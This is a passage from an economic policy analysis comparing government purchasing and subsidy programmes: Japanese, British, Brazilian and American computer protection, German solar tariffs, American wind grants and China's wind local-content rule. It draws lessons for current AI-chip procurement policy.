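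TSMC stopped supplying the intermediary in late 2024, so this form of leakage should shrink as the stock runs out. Memory may take longer to replace because Chinese makers are still learning to produce the most advanced types in volume. Export controls have blocked new sales of those types to China since December 2024.

SMIC depends on foreign machines to make its own dies. It prints its most advanced circuits with lithography equipment from the Dutch company ASML, and it has long bought other tools from American and Japanese suppliers. The rule covers only finished chips, so it doesn't reduce this dependence. The more accelerator orders Beijing reserves for Chinese makers, the more production lines SMIC has to equip, and foreign toolmakers gain from every line they can still legally supply.

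## Government computer purchases before AI: Japan, Britain, Brazil and the United States

China's chip rule is too recent and too secret for anyone to measure its results well. Four older attempts to favour domestically made computers are easier to judge. Japan financed rentals of Japanese machines, and its manufacturers came to compete with IBM. Britain reserved large government orders for one company, ICL, which a Japanese rival later bought. Brazil closed its market for small computers to foreign firms, at a high cost to users. The United States put a prohibitive duty on Japanese supercomputers to protect Cray. Less than four years later, Cray agreed to sell Japanese supercomputers itself.

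### Japan's rental company

In 1960 imports made up 70% of the Japanese market for digital computers, according to a 1980 study for the U.S. Congress. IBM and other foreign firms rented out their machines at a monthly rate of between a sixtieth and a fortieth of the purchase price, maintenance included. To match this offer, a Japanese maker had to pay to build each machine and then wait years to get its money back, so it needed more cash as it won more customers.

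In August 1961, Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) persuaded seven computer makers, including Fujitsu, Hitachi and NEC, to set up the Japan Electronic Computer Company (JECC), which bought their computers and rented them to users. The makers provided its capital of 1.05 billion yen, about $3 million. IPSJ Computer Museum's *Establishment of Japan Electronic Computer Company(JECC)* (2020) attributes half of that to the state, but GAO's *Industrial Policy* (1982), a study by the US Congress's audit office, reports that both the makers and the finance ministry rejected a state shareholding. The government instead supported JECC with loans from the state-owned Japan Development Bank.

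JECC charged a monthly rent of 1/44 of the sale price, according to Anchordoguy (1988), in *Mastering the market*. After the first year, a user could return the computer at three months' notice, and the maker had to buy it back at its remaining book value. Suppose a user rents a computer priced at 100 million yen and returns it after two years, and that book value falls evenly to zero over five years. The payments, in millions of yen, are:

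| | Maker | JECC | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | +100 | −100 | 0 |
| Two years' rent | 0 | +54.5 | −54.5 |
| Return of the machine | −60 | +60 | 0 |
| Total | +40 | +14.5 | −54.5 |

JECC pays the maker the full price on delivery, which the maker can spend on developing its next model. If the maker had rented out the machine itself, it would have received only 27 million yen in the first year. In effect, JECC gives it an interest-free loan of 60 million yen for two years.

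JECC has to cover its interest and running costs from the margin of 14.5 million yen. If it borrows the whole price at 7%, interest comes to about 11 million yen. At 10%, interest would be about 16 million, and JECC would lose money at that rent. Low-interest state loans therefore helped JECC keep its rents competitive with IBM's.

JECC excluded IBM and other foreign manufacturers. Under a local-content rule, it also refused to finance Japanese systems with more than about 25% foreign components. Government offices used about a quarter of all Japanese-made computers in the 1960s.

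### Why Japanese makers kept competing

JECC financed sales by buying whichever computer a user had chosen from its maker and renting it out. MITI had wanted more control. One of its early plans was for a single public-private company to handle research, production and sales (宮﨑, 2020, *JECC(日本電子計算機株式会社)の設立過程*). The makers said they supported MITI's plans but kept pressing for the freedom to sell their own machines, and JECC ended up handling only the rentals.

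The buy-back duty also hurt makers of poor computers, because unhappy users could return the machines. The duty became a heavy burden when IBM released a new generation of computers and older ones lost their appeal. From 1968 the government let makers set aside untaxed reserves to cover these losses.

IBM never left the Japanese market. In 1960 MITI let it manufacture in Japan and send profits home on condition that it license its basic patents to every interested Japanese maker. IBM Japan remained the largest seller until 1979, when Fujitsu overtook it with sales of 327 billion yen against 324 billion. That year Japan's computer exports also exceeded its imports for the first time. By GAO's figures, the six main Japanese makers' share of sales by the eight largest companies rose from 65% in 1976 to 72% in 1980, although part of the rise came from NEC counting more products as computers.

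### Did JECC or other policies make the difference?

In *Computers, Inc*, Anchordoguy argues that JECC played a key role in helping young firms compete with IBM. The main rival view is that Japan's success owed more to other policies or to the companies themselves. In *What's All This About Japanese Technology Policy?* (1993), Saxonhouse points out that the tax relief for buy-backs never exceeded 0.66% of Japanese firms' computer sales. The state also financed less than 2% of private companies' research.

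Those numbers don't settle how much JECC mattered. The 0.66% leaves out the cheap loans and the value to the makers of being paid on delivery. Saxonhouse also accepts that, until the 1970s, government support could steer bank lending towards new industries while Japanese companies had few other sources of finance.

The stronger reason to doubt JECC's effect is that it worked alongside several other policies. Around 1960 Japan raised its computer tariff from 15% to 25% and tightened the allocation of foreign currency for imports. Without those barriers, many JECC customers would probably have rented from IBM. In 1971 MITI organised the six makers into three pairs to develop rivals to IBM's 370 series, and they received 68.6 billion yen in subsidies between 1972 and 1976. The average annual subsidy was about 2% of the makers' 1976 computer sales. The state also lent nearly 30 billion yen to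 a 72 billion yen project to develop advanced memory chips.

Foreign partners also helped Japanese makers. One industry observer told GAO that the makers gained access to IBM's semiconductor technology, and began to build IBM-compatible machines, only after Fujitsu formed a joint venture with the American company Amdahl. JECC probably helped them most in the 1960s, when their most pressing problem was a lack of cash. The technology that let Fujitsu overtake IBM Japan came largely from research and licensing.

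### Britain's single supplier

The British government promoted a series of mergers that produced International Computers Limited (ICL) in 1968, and initially held 10.5% of the company's shares (Grace's Guide). Central government bought its large computers from ICL without inviting other bids, a minister told Parliament in 1971 (Hansard). It put most smaller computers out to tender but could prefer a British machine if the price difference was not "undue".

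A JECC customer could choose among several Japanese makers, but a British ministry that needed a large computer had to buy from ICL. Peter Gershon, who began his career at ICL, recalls in BCS's *ICL a British flagship* that most of his customers resented being told what to buy and were unhappy with the machines, which had many technical problems. The extra cost to taxpayers is hard to estimate because a ministry with only one bid had no other price to compare it with.

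ICL also received £40 million in loan aid in the early 1970s, even though the government was sceptical of industrial intervention. In 1978 the next government renewed the preference "for the time being" (Hansard (1978)), but European Community purchasing rules exempted computers only until the end of 1980. A new code on government purchasing under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the forerunner of the WTO's procurement agreement, also required a change. The state sold its ICL shares around the end of 1979, and the preference ended on 31 December 1980 (Hansard (1980)).

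Within months of losing the preference, ICL was in serious financial trouble. The loss can't have been the main cause, since ministries replace large computers only every few years and Britain was in a deep recession. In 1981 the government guaranteed £200 million of loans to ICL. That year the company agreed to use Fujitsu's chip technology in its next mainframes, and it sold powerful IBM-compatible mainframes that Fujitsu made. After more than a decade of reserved orders, ICL could not afford to develop its most important components alone.

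The British company STC bought ICL in 1984. Fujitsu bought 80% of ICL from STC in 1990, according to the Science Museum Group's *International Computers Limited*, and retired the ICL name in 2002. ICL's customers included the tax authority and the Ministry of Defence, so a foreign competitor acquired relationships that public orders had helped to build. The sale to Fujitsu came a decade after the purchasing preference had ended, and no condition on the original orders would have stopped it. Britain's current commitment to buy home-designed AI chips has no published ownership test.

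### Brazil's closed market

Brazil's military government went further in 1977, when it began reserving the small-computer market for Brazilian companies. IBM and Burroughs could still make mainframes there, but foreign firms could not sell microcomputers. The public sector and large Brazilian companies bought most of the legal output because they were easy targets for enforcement raids. Many smaller buyers turned to smugglers, who, according to one estimate, supplied 65% of the personal computer market by 1991.

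Luzio and Greenstein (1993), in *Measuring the Performance of a Protected Infant Industry*, estimated the cost to users. They collected newspaper price lists from October 1984 to July 1992, covering 513 Brazilian models. Simply comparing average prices would have been misleading, because computers in different countries and years had different memory, disks and processors. They therefore used a hedonic regression, which estimates how much each feature adds to the price:

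ln(price) = constant + Σ βₖ × featureₖ + effect of the quarter + effect of the model's age

This let them estimate what the same computer would have cost in Brazil and in the United States. They put the Brazilian price 87% higher in 1984 and 27% higher in 1988. But Brazilian machines were falling further behind in value for money. In 1985 they matched American ones from mid-1981, and by 1990 the lag was more than five years. The shrinking price gap and the growing lag are hard to reconcile, probably in part because Brazil froze its official exchange rate more than once in those years.

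To calculate the loss to buyers, let S be spending on legal computers, k the proportion by which prices would have fallen with free imports, and ε the percentage rise in purchases for each 1% fall in price. The loss is then

S × k × (1 + k × ε / 2)

The first part, S × k, is the overpayment on the computers people bought. The rest is the value of the computers they would have bought at lower prices. In 1984, S was $126.5 million and k was 0.466. With an ε of 1.5, taken from American data, the loss that year was $79.6 million. The loss over 1984–88 totalled $716 million, or 33% of spending.

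The journal version, Luzio and Greenstein (1995), lowered the estimate of the loss to nearly 20% of spending, which would be about $430 million over the same five years. Part of this was a transfer to Brazilian makers, so the loss to the whole economy was smaller. But much of the higher price came from inefficiency. Local-content rules made computer companies buy Brazilian components such as transistors and picture tubes at two to five times world prices.

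Brazilian companies had plenty of competition from one another, with ten producers supplying about 80% of legal sales, but they faced no legal foreign competition at home. They mostly reverse-engineered American designs and did not export. After Fernando Collor won the presidency on a promise to end the protection, quality-adjusted dollar prices fell much faster, by 15% a quarter after 1990 compared with 4.6% before. In inflation-adjusted local currency, the quarterly decline rose less, from 6.6% to 9.4%. Some producers quickly declined, and many engineers lost their jobs or became sales representatives for joint ventures with multinationals.

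Beck judges the policy more favorably in *Computer bargaining in Mexico and Brazil 1970-1990*, arguing that it drew Brazilian investors into computing, built local technical skills and limited the influence of multinationals for over a decade. These gains mattered less once the market opened, because the companies with those skills could not compete at world prices.

### The NEC supercomputer and the duty

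In May 1996 the National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR) in Colorado chose NEC supercomputers for its weather and climate models. According to the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, no federally funded body had chosen a foreign supercomputer before. NCAR had offered a fixed $35.25 million over five years and asked bidders how much computing they could provide for that sum, according to its computing director, Bill Buzbee, in documents that appear in the National Research Council's *Capacity of U.S. Climate Modeling to Support Climate Change Assessment Activities* (1998).

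NCAR's test required at least one machine that could sustain 5 gigaflops (billion calculations per second) on its climate model. NEC's prototype reached about 13. Cray offered eight computers of five types, but NCAR could test only one, which reached 5.4 gigaflops and made up about 10% of the bid's capacity. NCAR rejected the offer as too risky.

Cray, which held 60% of the world market for supercomputers, accused NEC of selling below cost ("dumping"). It said NEC was offering four supercomputers for the price of one, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Maker Cray Files Dumping Suit Against NEC*. Nextgov's *Cray alleges dumping following $35M award to NEC* (1996) reported that NEC's side replied by citing a NASA test in which its SX-4 gave three times the performance per dollar of Cray's T90. A low price could have reflected a better machine as well as a subsidy from NEC.

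The National Science Foundation, which funds NCAR, refused to approve the purchase until the government had settled the dumping complaint (Lane 1996, in *On Supercomputer Acquisition*). NCAR cancelled the deal in 1997. Weeks later the Commerce Department set the dumping margins at 454% for NEC and 173% for Fujitsu. At NEC's rate, a $10 million supercomputer would carry a duty of about $45 million.

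The 454% figure is weak evidence of what NEC's machines cost to make. NEC and Fujitsu had refused to take part in the investigation, so the department relied on figures from Cray's complaint, according to the Federal Register (1997) notice. A trade court later told the US International Trade Commission to reconsider whether Japanese imports threatened Cray. The commission reaffirmed its finding, with one commissioner dissenting.

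### What American scientists used instead

NCAR kept its Cray C90, which sustained about 5 gigaflops, and planned to add a parallel computer with 128 microprocessors, expected to sustain about the same speed. NEC's vector processors apply one instruction to a long list of numbers at once, which suits weather models. A parallel computer divides the work among many cheaper chips, so scientists have to rewrite their programs, and moving data between the chips takes time. In NCAR's tests, a single microprocessor ran at 7–17% of the speed of one NEC processor.

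Foreign weather centres moved ahead of American ones. By early 1998 the European forecasting centre had a Fujitsu machine capable of 80–100 gigaflops, and Canada's NEC machines could reach 40–50. The fastest American computer for climate modelling, a Cray T90 in Princeton, reached about 15 gigaflops.

The gap slowed the work of NCAR's scientists. They wanted to simulate 5,280 years of climate in two major studies, but their share of the C90 allowed only about 100 simulated years a month, so the studies would have taken almost four and a half years. A machine that sustained 20 gigaflops would have needed just over one year. With the new parallel computer, NCAR expected to finish the studies by late 1999 but had to postpone a more detailed model.

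In December 2000 a panel of government climate scientists found that Japanese vector computers were "essentially unavailable" to American researchers. It expected American scientists to have significantly less computing power than foreign centres for at least another three to five years (USGCRP). The panel said buying Japanese machines was the only quick way to close the gap. In 2015 the United States cut off China's Tianhe-2 supercomputer from Intel's accelerators, and this time foreign scientists had to wait.

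### Cray becomes NEC's distributor

On 28 February 2001, Cray agreed to ask the government to end the duty in return for the exclusive right to sell NEC's vector supercomputers in North America. NEC also invested $25 million in Cray's non-voting shares, according to SpaceDaily's *NEC And Cray Bury The Hatchet In Supercomputer Deal* (2001). The Commerce Department revoked the duty that May.

Cray had changed owners since the complaint, and its spokesman said the duty had probably helped IBM and Compaq more than Cray (GCN's *Scientists call for a climate research agency* (2001)). IBM and Compaq were already building the Energy Department's largest supercomputers. The duty kept out Japanese vector machines, but American buyers could buy parallel machines instead, and NCAR had told the trade commission that it would.

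Parallel computers were becoming more common anyway. By 2001 many users could match a supercomputer by linking ordinary computers together (La Rocque and Odessey, 2001, *Commerce Revokes Antidumping Order on Japanese Supercomputers*). Without the duty, NCAR would probably still have switched to parallel computers within a few years, but its scientists would have had the faster machines while they rewrote their software.

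### How Japan differed from the other three

| | Japan | Britain | Brazil | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition at home | Several domestic makers and IBM | One supplier of large machines | Many makers, no legal foreign rivals | One vector maker, several parallel ones |
| Exports | More than imports from 1979 | No export condition on the orders | Almost none | Cray already sold worldwide |
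| Access to foreign technology | IBM patents and American partners, from the early 1960s | Fujitsu chips, after the preference ended | Mostly copied designs | NEC machines from 2001 |
| End of the protection | Gradual, with the market more open from 1976 | End of 1980, under international rules | No date until 1990 | 2001, at Cray's request |

Competition between domestic makers was not enough, since Brazil had it too. Unlike Brazilian makers, Japanese makers also had to compete with IBM for customers and had licences to IBM's patents. Britain obtained Fujitsu's technology only when ICL was too weak to bargain for much.

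Japan had other advantages that a rental company could not create. Its main computer makers were large electronics groups that also made chips or telephone equipment, so they could share technology between divisions and carry losses for years. Their banks belonged to the same business groups and lent to them readily. ICL was a specialist computer company and had little other income to cover losses on computers.

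Expecting protection to end may also have helped the Japanese makers. By the early 1970s their government regarded opening the market as increasingly unavoidable, and the 1971 pairings gave them a few years to prepare. ICL was also warned, because the exemption from the European rules had a published expiry date. But the British government kept buying from ICL as before until the exemption expired, and a minister was still defending the policy in January 1980, less than a year before it ended (Hansard 1980).

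## Solar and wind subsidies without origin rules: Germany and the United States

The computer programmes all steered orders towards domestic makers, but Germany's solar subsidy did not. From 2000 Germany guaranteed a fixed price to anyone who generated solar electricity, regardless of who made the panels, and Chinese manufacturers won much of the business. In 2009 the United States began giving cash grants to wind farms, and most of the early money went to foreign-owned companies. Many of the turbines came from American factories, though, so less of the value left the country than the headlines suggested.

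### A fixed price for any panel

A feed-in tariff is a fixed price that grid companies must pay for each unit of renewable electricity. Germany's first feed-in tariff law, from 1990, did almost nothing for solar because the price was too low. The Renewable Energy Sources Act of 2000 set a solar price of about 51 euro cents per kilowatt-hour, many times the wholesale price, and guaranteed it for 20 years. Grid companies recovered the cost through a surcharge on electricity bills.

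At the 2009 rate of 43 cents per kilowatt-hour, a household whose 5-kilowatt rooftop system generated 4,500 kilowatt-hours a year would earn €1,935 annually, or €38,700 over 20 years. The payment was the same for German and Chinese panels. If the Chinese panels cost 50 cents a watt less, the household kept the €2,500 it saved, so it had a strong incentive to buy the cheapest panels that would last.

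The appendix to the 2000 Act listed creating industries and jobs among its aims (Hoppmann, Huenteler and Girod 2014, *Compulsive policy-making*), so leakage to foreign manufacturers counted against one of the Act's goals. But reserving the tariff for German panels would have broken both EU law and WTO rules.

Germany installed roughly this much solar capacity each year, in gigawatts (official counts differ by more than half a gigawatt in some years):

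| 2004 | 2005 | 2006 | 2007 | 2008 | 2009 | 2010 | 2011 | 2012 | 2013 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.3 | 1.9 | 4 | 7.4 | 7.5 | 7.6 | 3.3 | 1.9 |

Solar installations boomed in 2009–12, when panel prices fell faster than the feed-in tariff and made solar roofs very profitable. The government then cut the tariff sharply, and installations collapsed even though panels were cheaper than ever.

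Buchholz, Dippl and Eichenseer (2019), in *Subsidizing renewables as part of taking leadership in international climate policy*, put the cost of driving this progress at €112–122 billion. They compared Germany with a hypothetical country that entered the market in 2014, so the figure seems to measure the extra cost of starting early rather than the full cost. That is roughly €2,900 for each of Germany's 40 million households, though businesses paid part of it.

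### Chinese producers and the German failures

Chinese solar output grew by 76% a year between 2004 and 2013. China's share of world production rose from almost nothing in 2005 to 60% in 2013, according to Earth Policy Institute figures in Gentile, Hémous and Marullaz (2025), in *The Power of Industrial Policy*. Europe was the main market, and in 2011 it imported about €21 billion of solar panels and components from China.

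Solon, a Berlin panel maker, filed for insolvency in December 2011. Q-Cells, which was the world's largest maker of solar cells in 2008, followed in April 2012, and the South Korean group Hanwha bought it that year. As with ICL in Britain, a foreign competitor ended up owning a company that domestic subsidies had helped to build.

Chinese competition was only one cause of the German insolvencies. Manufacturers worldwide had expanded for a boom that did not last, and the resulting glut also bankrupted the main subsidiary of Suntech, China's best-known panel maker, in March 2013. The EU imposed duties on Chinese panels that year and soon replaced most of them with a minimum price, but Solon and Q-Cells had already become insolvent.

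### Did German subsidies build China's industry?

The timing supports the claim. China installed very little solar capacity at home before 2011, so its factories depended on exports, and Germany alone installed more than two-fifths of the world's new capacity in 2010. No Chinese city subsidized solar until 2007, when the industry was already growing fast.

German, Japanese, American and Taiwanese manufacturers could also sell to German households. The feed-in tariff therefore explains why manufacturers built many solar factories, but not why so many were in China.

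Subsidies from Chinese local governments are much of the missing explanation. Banares-Sanchez, Burgess and colleagues (2025), in *Ray of Hope?*, read every Chinese solar regulation in a national legal database and found 78 city subsidies, in 43 of 358 cities. They compared each group of cities that adopted subsidies with a weighted mix of cities that never did, with weights chosen so that both had followed the same path beforehand. Production subsidies raised solar firms' patenting by about 140% and led to large increases in revenue and exports.

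City subsidies for installing solar panels had no clear effect on local solar firms' patents, revenue or exports. Like Germany, these cities subsidized panels that could come from anywhere.

To find the national effect, Banares-Sanchez and colleagues built a model in which firms can also take business from other cities or learn from them. Without any city subsidies, the industry's revenue in 2020 would have been 3.7 times its 2006 level. With them it was 6 times. They conclude that the subsidies explain 38% of revenue growth, but that figure divides the gap by the final level. As a share of the growth itself, the gap is 46%:

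(6.0 − 3.7) / (6.0 − 1) = 0.46

The same correction raises the subsidies' share of the growth in innovation from 45% to 53%. The subsidies also account for half of the fall in prices. The growth that would have happened without them came mainly from rising energy demand in China and abroad, and the model does not separate out the part that German subsidies caused.

Cheap credit is harder to measure. In 2010 the state-owned China Development Bank offered solar manufacturers credit lines worth more than $30 billion, but they drew only part of it. A German manufacturer that lost money had to persuade private lenders to wait, while a Chinese one could often count on help from a state bank or a city government that wanted to keep the factory open.

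German companies also helped China compete by selling it equipment and materials. Engineering firms supplied production lines for solar cells and panels, and the chemical company Wacker supplied the purified silicon that goes into them. The geographer Michael Dunford and colleagues described this two-way trade in 2013. For example, if a German household spends €100 on a solar roof, including €50 on Chinese panels, and €10 of that €50 pays for German silicon and machines, then €40 leaves the country. Installers and German makers of the inverters that connect panels to the grid earn much of the rest. The comparable share leaving the country for a data centre in Australia was 84 out of 100.

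The machine sales were a mixed blessing, since each production line earned money once and then competed with German panel makers for years.

It is fairest to say that German demand let the solar industry grow early and Chinese support largely determined where it grew. *Cross-National Complementarity of Technology Push, Demand Pull, and Manufacturing Push Policies*, which covers American, German and Chinese solar policies from 1974 to 2013, also treats these policies as interacting. China stopped needing German demand fairly soon. Its own installations took off after 2012, as Germany's collapsed, and in 2023 it installed 217 gigawatts, about as much as the rest of the world combined.

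### Where the gains from innovation went

As with chips, a bigger market spreads the cost of a better design over more sales, which makes innovation more worthwhile. *Demanding Innovation* (Gerarden 2022) estimated how much subsidies to buyers affected innovation in this way, using data on 15 manufacturers with about 70% of the market for conventional solar panels in 2010–15. It measured innovation by the share of sunlight that a company's best panels turned into electricity. More efficient panels need less material per watt.

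In Gerarden's model, companies weigh the cost of each improvement against the extra profit it will bring. The average improvement cost about $109 million. If it saved one cent per watt and prices stayed the same, a company would have to sell 10.9 gigawatts to recover that cost, more than Germany installed in its best year.

Gerarden then modelled the market without any country's subsidies. Solar panel sales in 2010–15 would have been 51% lower even if costs had fallen just as fast, and 78% lower when the model also let companies respond by innovating less. Germany's subsidies accounted for 24% of the 51% gap, or about 12% of world sales.

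The most relevant result for leakage comes from a scenario that removes only the German subsidies. Gerarden found that, of the extra panels installed because those subsidies led manufacturers to innovate, 86% were outside Germany. This figure covers only the effect through innovation. It is not the share of subsidy money that went abroad or the share of the benefit that foreign manufacturers received.

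The 78% is much less certain than the 51%. Efficiency improvements explain only 3–32% of the fall in production costs, and Gerarden assumes that subsidies sped up all the other cost reductions in the same proportion. Innovation adds 4% to the economic benefits of subsidies if only the efficiency gains are counted, but more than doubles them under the broader assumption. The data also start in 2010, a decade after the German law, so the model misses the years when German demand probably mattered most.

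Peters, Schneider and colleagues (2012), in *The impact of technology-push and demand-pull policies on technical change*, studied solar patents in 15 OECD countries between 1978 and 2005. Market growth from a country's own demand policies raised its patenting no more than market growth from foreign ones, but they found no evidence that public support for research raised patenting abroad. A government that wants its own companies to innovate therefore has more reason to pay for research than for purchases. The sample excludes China, which is not an OECD member, and ends just before its rise, so the study provides little evidence about Chinese firms.

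### Was it a gift to the world?

Defenders of the German policy can accept that the benefits leaked and argue that this was the point. Climate change depends on global emissions, so a panel in India helps the climate as much as one in Bavaria. Buchholz and colleagues describe the tariff as a form of climate leadership, because it created reliable demand that made panels cheaper for everyone.

Gerarden's estimates suggest that users gained most from solar subsidies. Removing all countries' subsidies would have cost panel buyers $69 billion and manufacturers only $3.3 billion, in present value over 2010–29, using the broader assumption about innovation. Panels are nearly identical and many companies make them, so competition passed most of the savings on to buyers. A subsidy for AI data centres might work differently, because Nvidia has far fewer rivals and can keep more of the gain.

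However, the law promised German households industry, and they did not vote to spend more than €100 billion for the world's benefit. Most of the German solar industry's 130,000 jobs were in installation, according to a policy brief from Harvard's Belfer Center, which describes these jobs as less secure and worse paid than manufacturing jobs. Installation jobs depended on new orders, so many disappeared when installations collapsed after 2012.

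Some economists doubt that the world gained as much as it seems. Gentile and colleagues found that solar companies outside China patented less when they were more exposed to Chinese competition. They counted a company as more exposed if, before the Chinese subsidies, it had patented in countries that were important markets for Chinese exporters. In their preliminary model, Chinese subsidies speed up the spread of solar power at first but can slow it later if innovation moves from better researchers to worse ones. ITIF, a Washington think tank, argues in *The Impact of China’s Production Surge on Innovation* (2020) that very cheap standard panels pushed out promising alternative technologies.

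The worry about worse researchers looks weaker now. Chinese laboratories set none of the world records for solar cell efficiency before 2005 and now set almost half, according to a 2026 summary by Banares-Sanchez and colleagues, who still call the effect on solar industries elsewhere an open question. But a country that needs cheap electricity today benefits from the panels it can buy, and the lost alternatives might never have worked.

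Keeping Chinese panels out would also have had a drawback. Gentile and colleagues cite two studies that found American tariffs on Chinese solar products raised American production modestly but cut installations substantially.

### American grants for wind farms

American wind farms normally received a federal tax credit for each kilowatt-hour they generated in their first ten years. A credit is useful only to a company with enough tax to pay, so developers used to bring in banks as investors who could claim it. The financial crisis wiped out many of the banks' profits, so they lost interest in tax credits. Under Section 1603 of the 2009 stimulus law, the Treasury offered a cash grant of 30% of a project's cost instead. The law's Buy American clause applied only to public buildings and public works, so it did not cover private projects that received the grant.

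In October 2009 the Investigative Reporting Workshop, a journalism centre at American University in Washington, reported that 84% of roughly the first $1 billion in stimulus grants had gone to foreign wind companies. The Spanish company Iberdrola received more than half of the first payments. The report caused an outcry because the stimulus was supposed to create American jobs. Anger grew when investors hoped to get a grant for a planned Texas wind farm with Chinese-made turbines. Senator Charles Schumer asked the government to refuse, and the backers responded by promising to build a turbine factory in the United States.

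The 84% figure probably overstates the foreign share of the American wind industry. Large American utilities with big tax bills could still use the ordinary tax credits, while foreign companies new to the country, with little American tax to offset, had more reason to take cash grants. The early grants also went to the companies that finished building first.

### Owners, brands and value added

The industry's main answer was that foreign companies also manufactured in the United States. By 2009 Denmark's Vestas was making blades in Colorado, Germany's Siemens in Iowa and Spain's Gamesa in Pennsylvania, while GE, the largest American maker, imported many of its parts. Gerarden, Reguant and Xu (2025) similarly note in *The Role of Industrial Policy in the Renewable Energy Sector* that European manufacturers today make parts for American wind farms on both sides of the Atlantic.

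The foreign share depends heavily on what one counts:

| What one counts | Foreign share | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Companies that received grants | 84% | First $1 billion or so of grants |
| Turbine brands | About 54% | All capacity installed in 2009 |
| Imports as a share of turbine cost | About 40% | All turbines installed in 2009 |
| Imports as a share of the whole wind farm's cost | About 28% | Same, if turbines are 70% of the cost |

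The brand and import figures come from the Energy Department's market report for 2009, when GE and the smaller American maker Clipper supplied about 46% of new capacity. They cover the whole market, but foreign brands may have done better on the farms that took grants, since Iberdrola was a major shareholder in Gamesa. The last row counts foundations, roads, construction work and everything else except the turbines as supplied by American companies. It also leaves out the profits that foreign turbine makers earned in their American factories, so the true share of value earned abroad was probably somewhat higher.

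A wind farm that cost $100 million received a $30 million grant and imported about $28 million of equipment, or 93 cents of imports per dollar of public money. Analysts at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated in 2010 that as much as 2,400 of the roughly 6,400 megawatts that chose the grant in 2009 would not have come online that year without it. If the grants were responsible for that full 37.5%, they caused about 35 cents of imports per dollar, close to the 33 cents estimated for Virginia's data-centre tax break.

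None of these counts measures how much foreign owners gained from the grants. The owners kept the farms' future profits, but most would have looked for a way to use the tax credits if the grants had not existed. What they gained from the programme was the difference in value between cash and a credit that was hard to sell in 2009, which was much less than the whole grant.

Much of the turbine manufacturing would probably have been in America even without political pressure. Wind turbines are huge and expensive to move, so manufacturers build many of the parts close to their customers. Solar panels are cheap to ship, and manufacturing moved to the country with the lowest costs. Gerarden, Reguant and Xu find that international trade in solar products is about ten times as large as trade in wind products. AI accelerators are worth far more per kilogram than solar panels, so a government that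 subsidises data centres can't count on shipping costs to attract chip factories.

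## Local-content rules for wind and solar equipment: China, Ontario and India

Local-content rules in China, Ontario and India required wind and solar projects to use enough locally made equipment to get a permit or subsidy, whereas Germany's solar tariff and the American wind grants let buyers choose their equipment. While China's rule was in force, Chinese turbine makers took over a market that foreign companies had dominated. Ontario gained factories, but some closed when the orders ran out. India's first rule covered only one kind of solar panel, and many developers imported the other kind.

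### China's 70% rule

China's planning agency, the NDRC, first set local-content rules for a few large wind farms whose developers it chose by auction. It required at least 50% domestic equipment in 2003 and 70% from 2004 (Dai and colleagues). In 2005, Notice 1204 extended the 70% rule to all new wind farms. Turbines had to meet it before a project could get building approval, according to the IEA's *Notice on the removal of local content requirement in wind power projects*. The rule applied equally to foreign and Chinese manufacturers (Mondaq, 2010) and depended on where parts were made, so a turbine from a Spanish company's Tianjin factory could qualify.

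Foreign makers' share of the market fell every year:

| | New capacity (MW) | Foreign makers' share | Foreign makers' sales (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 197 | 75% | 150 |
| 2005 | 507 | 70% | 350 |
| 2006 | 1,288 | 55% | 710 |
| 2007 | 3,311 | 42% | 1,390 |
| 2008 | 6,154 | 24% | 1,500 |
| 2009 | 13,803 | 14% | 1,930 |
| 2012 | 13,000 | 7.5% | 980 |

The shares up to 2008 come from Zhang (2009). The 2009 figure, which covers Western makers, comes from Windfair's *Major wind energy players fall behind in China's 'Tough' wind market* (2010), and the 2012 row comes from *Challenges Faced by China Compared with the US in Developing Wind Power* (Lu, McElroy and colleagues, 2016). Other counts differ by a few points. For example, APPrO's *China about to enter the world market as a major exporter* puts the domestic makers' share at 25% in 2004 and 87% in 2009.

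Foreign makers' share fell, but the last column shows that they sold more than five times as much in 2009 as in 2005, because the Chinese market had grown 27-fold. Their sales halved only after the NDRC dropped the rule in late 2009, although the market was about as large in 2012 as in 2009.

### How Chinese firms learned to make turbines

Chinese firms got their designs by buying licences, designing turbines with foreign engineers, and eventually buying foreign design firms. Goldwind, now the world's largest turbine maker, did all three. In 1997 its predecessor licensed a 600-kilowatt turbine from Jacobs, and soon afterwards a 750-kilowatt one from Repower, both German companies. Goldwind insisted that both contracts include training, so its engineers went to Germany and German experts taught on site in China.

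In 2003 Goldwind began work on a 1.2-megawatt gearless turbine with Vensys, a German design firm that needed a partner with a factory. The prototype was running by 2005, and by 2009 Goldwind had developed 2.5- and 3-megawatt versions itself. Goldwind bought 70% of Vensys in 2008, which gave it the firm's intellectual property and control of its research.

The leading turbine makers had little reason to license designs to companies that might undercut them. Lewis, in *Technology Transfer in the Wind Power Industry*, found that Chinese firms dealt mostly with small European firms, which had less to lose from new competitors and more to gain from the fees. Sinovel, for instance, got a licence from Fuhrländer of Germany. These licences often covered older, smaller models or restricted exports, which gave Chinese firms a reason to move to joint design. The state also paid part of the Chinese firms'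 licensing costs, according to *The Unsustainable Rise of the Chinese Wind Turbine Manufacturing Industry* (Lam, Branstetter and Azevedo, 2014).

The big foreign turbine makers passed on their knowledge through their suppliers. Bradsher (2026), in *China's Big Bet on Wind Power Is Paying Off*, describes how Spain's Gamesa, which had 30% of the Chinese market when the local-content rule came in, trained more than 500 Chinese suppliers to make components from its designs. By 2009 its turbines for China had 95% Chinese components. The same suppliers then sold to Gamesa's new Chinese rivals, and Gamesa's market share fell to 3%.

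I doubt that the rule was the only cause. Goldwind's licences and its work with Vensys began before Notice 1204. Shipping costs also favoured local production, as they did in the United States, where domestic parts made up about 60% of turbine costs in 2009 even though private wind farms faced no such rule. But Gamesa's local share went far above 60%, and it would probably not have trained so many suppliers so quickly if its access to the market had not depended on local content.

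### What the turbines' performance cost

Lu and colleagues scored each country's turbines by comparing their actual output with what a standard 2.5-megawatt GE turbine would have produced at the same sites. In 2012 China scored 0.782 and the United States 0.935, so the Chinese fleet produced about 16% less than the American one after allowing for wind, grid connections and curtailment (available power the grid did not take). Chinese wind farms also had tower collapses, blade ruptures and fires from the second half of 2009.

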